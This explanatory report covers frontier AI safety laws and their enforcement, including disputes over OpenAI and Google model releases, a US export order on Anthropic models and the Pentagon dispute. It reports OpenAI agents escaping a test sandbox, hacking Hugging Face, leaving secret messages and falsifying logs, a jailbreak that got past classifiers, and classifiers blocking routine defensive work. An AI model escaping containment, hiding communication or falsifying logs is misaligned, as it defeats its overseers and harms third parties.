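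Fines have had little effect so far. As of March 2026, Italy's Garante was the only European authority to have reached a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, and its fine had been overturned. Losing access to a market has been more effective, but only against companies that want to return. The Garante also blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, after its developers said that European law did not apply to them. More than a year later, the ban was still in place and the developers had not released a safer version in Italy.

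## Laws that make companies follow their own safety policies

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules for general-purpose AI directly target dangerous models, unlike the GDPR, but they leave most of the standards to the developers. A company writes and discloses its own safety framework, and answers to officials if it doesn't follow it. Promises that a company could once break at little legal risk therefore become legal obligations, though the company can still rewrite them.

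### How the three laws work

SB 53 covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Its main duties apply to developers of such models that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The text of the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these companies to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the protection of unreleased weights, outside assessments, and the danger from models that only staff use. The company must also:

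- publish a report on each new model no later than its launch, with a summary of its risk assessments and their results;
- publish any material change to the framework within 30 days and give a reason for it;
- send California's Office of Emergency Services regular, confidential summaries of the risks from internal use;
- report critical safety incidents to the same office;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether it follows its framework.

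Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. The law gives no official the power to approve or block a launch.

New York nearly enacted a stricter law. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill that December in return for amendments that removed this ban. The law firm Fisher Phillips described the final law as narrower and less punitive. It uses California's computing threshold, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. But it gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The department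 may be able to make the duties more specific without a new law.

In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but gives little detail on how. A code of practice published in July 2025 provides that detail. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, while those that refuse have to show it in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories send their frameworks to the European Commission and have to publish a summary only where this helps to assess or reduce risk. The code goes further than the American laws in one respect, because a signatory may not proceed with a model unless it has judged the risk acceptable, using criteria that it proposes itself.

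| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act and code (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 calculations | More than 10^26 calculations | Generally more than 10^25 calculations |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | None |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
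| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties: 2 August 2025. Fines: 2 August 2026 |

New York changed the maximum penalty when it amended the RAISE Act. The law firm Morrison Foerster listed a maximum of $3 million for repeat violations in *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, and a maximum of $1 million per violation in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*.

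The European penalties are much larger. For a developer with $20 billion in annual sales, a 3% penalty would be $600 million. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to conduct its own evaluations of a model and restrict its sale in the EU. It is therefore the only one of the three authorities that could use these laws to keep a model off the market.

### The company chooses the content

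The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of an early draft of SB 53 that the bill set no particular standards for companies' safety plans. The same is true of the final law, which requires a company to describe how it sets capability thresholds but does not specify where to set them.

Laws that make companies follow their own safety policies can reward vague policies. Before SB 53, a company that made a detailed promise gained some public trust and risked mainly embarrassment if it broke the promise. If it now puts the same promise in the framework SB 53 requires, each breach could cost up to $1 million, so its lawyers have good reason to suggest softer wording.

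xAI's experience shows how exposed a precise promise can be. In August 2025 the company published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, as Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, recounts. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Anyone could compare the two numbers, and if SB 53 had been in force, the attorney general could have done so too. A promise to "take honesty into account" would have been almost impossible to break.

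Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' safety promises. Her main example is Anthropic, which published its Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. She describes the framework as much less detailed than the policy, because it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The policy stayed voluntary, so in February 2026 Anthropic could legally drop its commitment to pause.

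SB 53 still affects the voluntary policy, because it bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. Anthropic is free to weaken the policy, but it would break the law if it told the public it was following the policy when it wasn't.

Gallagher cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks SB 53's lack of prescriptive rules is arguably a strength because the technology changes too quickly for officials to define the best standards. Anthropic's difficulty in writing its own ASL-4 safeguards in advance supports his argument. Gallagher accepts that legislators should not write technical standards, but she doesn't want the regulated companies to write them either. She points to accounting, which, unlike AI, has an independent board of experts that writes the rules for American companies and a federal regulator that oversees the board.

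### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as the first model the company treated as reaching its High threshold for hacking. It was also the first model to reach the warning score on all three of OpenAI's main hacking tests. OpenAI was not certain that the model belonged at High but could not rule it out, so it added safeguards as a precaution.

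OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against misuse by customers and separate safeguards against the model itself, in case it deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. Within days of the launch, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the second kind. SB 53 had made the framework binding, so a breach could have led to a penalty.

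The dispute was about how to read the framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified this in the system card. OpenAI read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model that combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. Based on indirect tests and the opinion of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

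Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, read the same documents and found them unambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks without help, so OpenAI could hardly be sure that its successor lacked autonomy. It also argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the launch.

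OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because a model that cannot work alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything. But the company handled uncertainty inconsistently. It added safeguards when it could not rule out dangerous hacking ability, yet it left safeguards out based on indirect tests of long-range autonomy, which it admitted it had no definitive way to measure. OpenAI could easily have avoided the dispute by amending the sentence and publishing a reason, as SB 53 allows. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little.

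The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation. No penalty or official finding about the model has become public, so the meaning of the disputed wording is still unsettled. The Midas Project cannot take the matter to court itself, because only the attorney general can enforce this part of the law.

A week after OpenAI's launch, a similar problem arose when Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. Google's framework requires new safety tests when an update brings a "material increase in performance". The updated mode scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that its tests of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then said it had also run additional tests. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, with its own model card, the Midas Project suspected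 that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, but outsiders could not check this.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, a legal document in which it promised to assess each new model for four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each danger, it would assign the model to one of three tiers, with safeguards for each tier.

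In September, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of ignoring this system. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its existing practices matched legal requirements.

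That reply is fairly convincing for hacking and biological weapons, which OpenAI had tested and reported under the older framework, but less so for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not treat as a separate danger. SB 53 requires a company to summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it carries out under its framework, and the law counts a model that evades its developer's control as a source of such risk. OpenAI may have assigned tiers without publishing them, but it would then have to explain why the summaries left them out.

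If a court treated each of the three launches as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million, a small sum for a company that Gallagher reports was worth $730 billion. A public finding that OpenAI had broken a safety law would probably hurt it more than the fine, especially before a sale of shares.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, its agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face stopped the attack and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents were responsible.

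SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can take any of these forms:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 possible deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage);
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

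Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the damage was limited, so the law could apply only if the agents had deceived OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubted that the law applied. In July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest condition to meet was a materially higher catastrophic risk, because the break-in was a long way from mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. New York's law and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition, so they would leave the same gap.

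KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a simpler reason, that the law expressly excludes safety evaluations. This overstates the exclusion, which covers only tests designed to provoke deception, whereas OpenAI was testing hacking ability.

Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Later that month, the research organisation METR published an investigation that found the agents had left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. These findings strengthen the case that the agents deceived OpenAI, but they do not settle whether the incident showed a large enough increase in catastrophic risk to require a report.

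A mandatory report would have given the state very little information, because it has to include only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. The public would have learned nothing from the report, because such reports are exempt from California's public records law.

OpenAI could also have broken SB 53 by failing to follow its framework. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) in July that the attack appeared to put OpenAI's models at the Critical level, where the company had promised to pause development. But under the framework, OpenAI decides when a model has reached Critical, and it first publicly raised that possibility in August, for Astra. An outsider who thinks a company has crossed its own threshold has to wait for the company to agree or persuade the attorney general to challenge its judgement.

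State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. That bill would have required companies to undergo annual outside audits and to be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, after OpenAI and other companies opposed it. Audits might have found the weak test environment, but it is uncertain whether they would have found it before July.

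### Why OpenAI asked for a stronger law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger security rules throughout development. It did not support SB 53 until Governor Newsom signed it.

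The break-in had exposed the gap that OpenAI wanted to close, and the company said it hoped to raise safety standards across the industry. It also had commercial reasons to want a law. After the attack it had begun to monitor its own training runs more closely, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a law would make its large competitors bear similar costs. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warning of a "regulatory moat" that keeps smaller developers out. Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary.

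The moat argument depends on who would have to comply. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a start-up would be largely unaffected unless legislators also lowered that threshold. The burden would fall mainly on companies such as Google, Meta and xAI. Burdening these rivals still helps OpenAI, but a company would also want them bound by such a law if it feared that its own caution would let them get ahead.

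OpenAI also wanted states to pass compatible laws that would eventually become the national standard, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism." Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, pointed out that some of the companies now asking for regulation had tried to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier. OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, and Politico reported that there might not be time to change the law.

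### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. In his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. He argues that the attack on Hugging Face was entirely foreseeable and alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and obstructed his investigation. He writes that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims.

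OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major developer had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

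The complaint alleges that a company broke its own policies, as a case under SB 53 might, but its title page cites two much older parts of California law, on unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition law bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. A public nuisance is something that endangers or obstructs the public at large, and a court can order whoever is responsible to end it.

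Bonta probably chose these laws because he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, and SB 53 provides only a penalty for breaches of its safety duties. Another likely reason is that he doesn't have to show that the break-in was a critical safety incident, when the state's emergency office had said it wasn't. Penalties under the unfair competition law can also be large, since courts may count each deceptive communication separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, under that law and the state's false advertising law, over its marketing of surgical mesh.

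SB 53 may still matter in the case because a state can use a breach of another statute to prove an unlawful business practice, and SB 53 does not change a company's duties under other laws. OpenAI's published framework could also be evidence of what it told the public. Other states had considered a similar approach in August, when 15 attorneys general ordered OpenAI to preserve its records and warned that it might have violated consumer protection law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026).

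Bonta's suit is risky because general laws do not closely fit AI testing. He will have to persuade a court that OpenAI's statements about security were misleading when it made them, or that experiments inside a company endanger the public enough to be a nuisance. The suit concerns how OpenAI develops and tests its models, so a court order could slow later releases, but the filing is not known to have delayed any.

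### The EU investigations

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. According to Euronews, the Commission had asked them by mid-October how they contained and tested their models.

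Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not apply, because it exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. If they are right, the Commission could regulate a model on sale but not a more dangerous one inside a laboratory. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and the agents reached real companies' computers, but legislators were thinking of planned trials rather than escapes.

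The argument is weaker for OpenAI than it first appears. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June. In its guidelines, the Commission also counts a model's life from the start of its main training run and expects developers to manage serious risks throughout.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission only gained the power to fine on 2 August 2026, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. This timing could help OpenAI, because the Commission may find it easier to act on what a company did after that date, such as how it reported the incident and whether it repaired its safeguards.

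### What the laws changed

No public evidence shows that SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU's rules for general-purpose AI have delayed or changed a particular release. It is early to expect any, because the RAISE Act is not yet in force, SB 53 took effect 11 months ago, and the European Commission gained the power to issue fines four months ago.

Two OpenAI decisions come closest to showing a law making a company follow its own safety policy. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed full developer access to GPT-5.3-Codex because of the hacking risk. OpenAI later slowed work on Astra. It cited its Preparedness Framework in both cases. SB 53 gave OpenAI a legal reason to follow the framework, but the company had followed similar procedures before the law existed, and no public evidence shows whether it acted because of the law or continued its existing practice.

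The clearest effect of these laws is that Anthropic and OpenAI each now keep two frameworks, one for legal purposes and one for their own. OpenAI published its legal framework three months after the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex. European law is a better explanation for it than a wish for safer wording after that argument, because the framework covers the same four dangers that the EU code requires signatories to assess.

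SB 53 also makes it harder for companies to repeat some of their earlier conduct. Google excused its late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the release experimental, but SB 53 has no exception for experimental releases. Under the law, a model is deployed when the developer makes it available to any outsider, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A large developer that did the same today could face a penalty, although the easiest way to comply would be to finish the paperwork sooner without improving the model.

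It has also become riskier for companies to change their safety policies without announcing it. When Anthropic dropped its ASL-4 promise, it recorded the change only in a change log. If it now made a similar material change to the safety framework that the law requires, it would have to publish the new text prominently and justify the change. It could still edit its voluntary policy without doing either.

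State officials should also be learning more about models that the public cannot use from companies' regular summaries of internal risk. How much they learn is unclear, because the summaries are confidential and the companies write them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual, anonymised report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Under the present definition of such incidents, the report may cover few or none.

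## Government orders and requests that changed a release

In June 2026, the US government changed two AI releases within two weeks. It ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models for all users. It then asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers first, and OpenAI agreed. President Trump had just signed an executive order that made government review of new models voluntary. Neither change was made under an AI-specific law, and no public evidence shows that such a law has delayed a release.

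### The executive order of 2 June

The government was already testing some models before release. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, access to their major new models before and after launch. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and continued the testing. The agreements did not give CAISI the power to stop a launch.

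Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April because of its hacking ability, made officials want a more regular process, but they disagreed about how strict it should be. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* reports that the administration considered mandatory reviews. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed the signing, saying he did not want to get in the way of the country's lead over China. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer gave it to other partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30.

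The text, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design a process with four steps:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
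3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so a developer that takes part could wait well over a month before general sale.

The order adds that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or advance clearance. This gives developers only limited protection, because the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, including the Commerce Department's power over exports, and gives companies no rights that they could enforce in court.

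Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the order sets no penalty for refusing a voluntary review, but that a company that refuses may find it harder to win government contracts or be chosen as a trusted partner. Some supporters of the order thought it was too weak. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit, told Roll Call that Congress should make the reviews mandatory.

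### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, it received a letter barring all foreign nationals from using them. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, says the letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

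#### Why everyone lost access

US export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, known as a "deemed export". The letter therefore covered a French engineer in Seattle as well as a customer in Paris, and it also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Many people also use Claude through another company's software, so Anthropic may never deal with them directly. Greenberg Traurig warned business customers that even an automated agent could pass a foreign employee's request to one of the banned models. Anthropic could either break the order or disable the models for everyone, and it disabled them that evening. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

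The Commerce Department's order thus caused a worldwide recall, even though its terms let Americans keep using the models. It is unclear whether officials intended the recall. If they had wanted only to keep the models from foreigners, they could have given Anthropic a few weeks to build identity checks, but that delay would have left the suspected weakness open.

#### What Amazon had found

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, a launch partner in Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the report in general terms. The researchers had found a way to word requests so that Fable 5 identified several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

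Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. On this evidence, Amazon's method gave an attacker nothing that was hard to get elsewhere.

Anthropic attributes the result to how it had set its safeguards. The classifiers meant to block dangerous requests also block many that are probably harmless, such as some routine searches for bugs. This safety margin makes dangerous requests less likely to get through, but it also means that someone can get past the classifiers without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic thinks Amazon's researchers did this. A universal jailbreak would be much more serious, and Anthropic knew of none for Fable 5.

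Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion, but it named the models it had compared, three of which belonged to other companies. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also described the capabilities in the Amazon report as not cutting-edge "by all accounts". The government has not published its own analysis.

Officials were apparently more worried about what people might find next. CyberScoop reports that Amazon's findings convinced them that jailbreaks exposing the model's more dangerous abilities would soon follow. This fear was reasonable, because two months earlier the model's developer had called models of its class too dangerous for general release. However, nobody can currently promise that a model is immune to jailbreaks. Anthropic argued that recalling models for a narrow weakness of this kind would essentially stop all new launches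 by leading developers.

#### Was it punishment?

Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some people saw the order as further retaliation against Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, could not tell whether officials were targeting the company or were extreme national security hawks. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus argued that a company that keeps calling its product a munition should expect a government to eventually believe it.

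The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that capability mattered, because the government was not fighting OpenAI in court. The government also lifted the controls within three weeks, although a hostile administration could have kept them longer. But it gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI a request, and it has not explained the difference. One possible reason is that GPT-5.6 was not yet on sale, so officials could ask OpenAI to wait. Consultation alone does not explain the difference, because Anthropic had also worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch.

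#### How the models came back

On 26 June, the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after withdrawing it. Some trade websites had wrongly reported that the models returned on 18 June. Many of Anthropic's Glasswing partners, including those outside the United States, were still waiting for Mythos 5 at the end of June.

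Anthropic had trained a new classifier for Fable 5 that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Customers had already complained that the original safeguards were too broad, and some security professionals said they interfered with routine defensive work.

The order clearly caused the withdrawal. It very probably also caused the new classifier, since Anthropic considered the behaviour the classifier blocked to be low-risk. It is doubtful that the classifier made anyone much safer. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. An attacker could also still use a weaker model for help with the tasks in Amazon's report.

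Anthropic's promises about later models may matter more. It committed to giving designated officials earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to provide staff and computing power for government tests and to notify officials quickly of serious jailbreaks. Some of these commitments continued earlier cooperation, and no public document shows whether the Commerce Department demanded any of them in return for lifting the controls.

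Anthropic also proposed a common scale for judging jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much skill and effort someone needs to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

Amazon's method would score very low on the first point if Anthropic's comparison is correct. An agreed scale would at least have given the company and the Commerce Department something specific to argue about before the recall.

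### The preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with officials since before Anthropic withdrew its models. In the last week of June, two White House offices asked the company to initially release the model only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* identifies the offices as the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

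OpenAI began the preview on 26 June with three versions of the model, called Sol, Terra and Luna. The company wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was limiting access at the government's request and had told officials about the partners' participation. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, describe more government control. They report that the government had to clear each customer, with OpenAI sending names and officials giving feedback.

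OpenAI presented its cooperation as voluntary but objected to this kind of access process becoming the long-term default, saying the process kept the best tools from users, businesses and people defending computer systems. It agreed to a short-term restriction as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". Altman told employees in a memo that this was not the company's preferred long-term model.

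CAISI tested GPT-5.6 further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that all three versions would go on general release two days later. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, citing the executive order of 2 June and saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

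The denial is hard to reconcile with how other officials had talked. Before the preview, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6, a source told Axios. When the controls on Anthropic's models ended, Lutnick wrote publicly that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". No statute required OpenAI to get approval, as the White House said, but OpenAI had good reason to think launching without it would be risky.

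#### How voluntary was it?

The request to OpenAI was not legally binding, and no official could have fined the company for launching GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. But the Commerce Department could have sent OpenAI a letter like the one it had sent Anthropic two weeks earlier. The department's controls on Fable 5 were still in force that day, and other companies could see their effects. OpenAI's remark about the strongest path to broader availability suggests that it expected a refusal to delay the full release longer than the preview would.

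The Irish regulator's objection to Google's Bard in 2023 also changed a release without a formal order, but Google could read the legal duty behind the objection and prepare the missing assessment. OpenAI had no comparable text to read because the executive order's tests and thresholds did not exist yet, so it could not know what result would satisfy officials.

The preview lasted 13 days, but the request may not account for all of them. OpenAI planned two more weeks of testing by human experts before the general launch, and wrote that it was releasing the model in phases partly because tests cannot capture every way people might misuse a model. The company is not known to have announced an earlier date for general release. Its own safety framework did not require the restriction, since OpenAI had found that Sol was below the Critical threshold for hacking. The request most clearly affected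 who got the model first, since a company would not normally show the government a list of its first customers and wait for comments.

### The Pentagon's demand for fewer limits

The Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for refusing to remove some restrictions on how the military could use Claude, while another part of the government was asking developers for more restrictions. The military had been using Claude with few problems. The history below comes mainly from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

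US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons would act without human control. These limits existed only in the contract, as Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon was using the model and had no technical means of enforcing them. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of checks, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

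In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new department-wide AI platform. The Pentagon now wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind, and that Claude was not reliable enough for weapons without human control. Other developers accepted the Pentagon's standard, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

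Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to protect military systems from sabotage, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits, on the grounds that the company was essential to national security. Anthropic refused.

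On the day of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even activity unrelated to defence. Several agencies began blocking Claude within hours. Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March.

#### The case for each side

The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a supplier that might alter its model to prevent lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, wrote a four-page memo that described Claude as a "black box" under the control of a hostile company. He also said Anthropic had wanted officials to call it in real time to ask for exceptions to its limits. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the Pentagon's position for the America First Policy Institute,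 a think tank that supports Trump's policies. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI reserving control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic replied that it could not change or shut down Claude once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. New versions do not install automatically, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each one before use. Amodei had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic said it was being punished for its views on AI safety.

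The Pentagon's argument is stronger for future versions than for the model it already had, because training determines what a model refuses to do and tests may not reveal every refusal. In 2025, for instance, the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts, although the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Concern about an unreliable model could justify choosing another supplier, but it does not explain why an aircraft parts maker should stop using Claude to answer customer emails.

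The government later narrowed its position in court. Justice Department lawyers accepted that military contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

#### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws to designate Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She thought officials' behaviour did not fit their stated fear of sabotage. The day after completing the formal designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close"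 to a deal. By April, the government was also discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos Preview.

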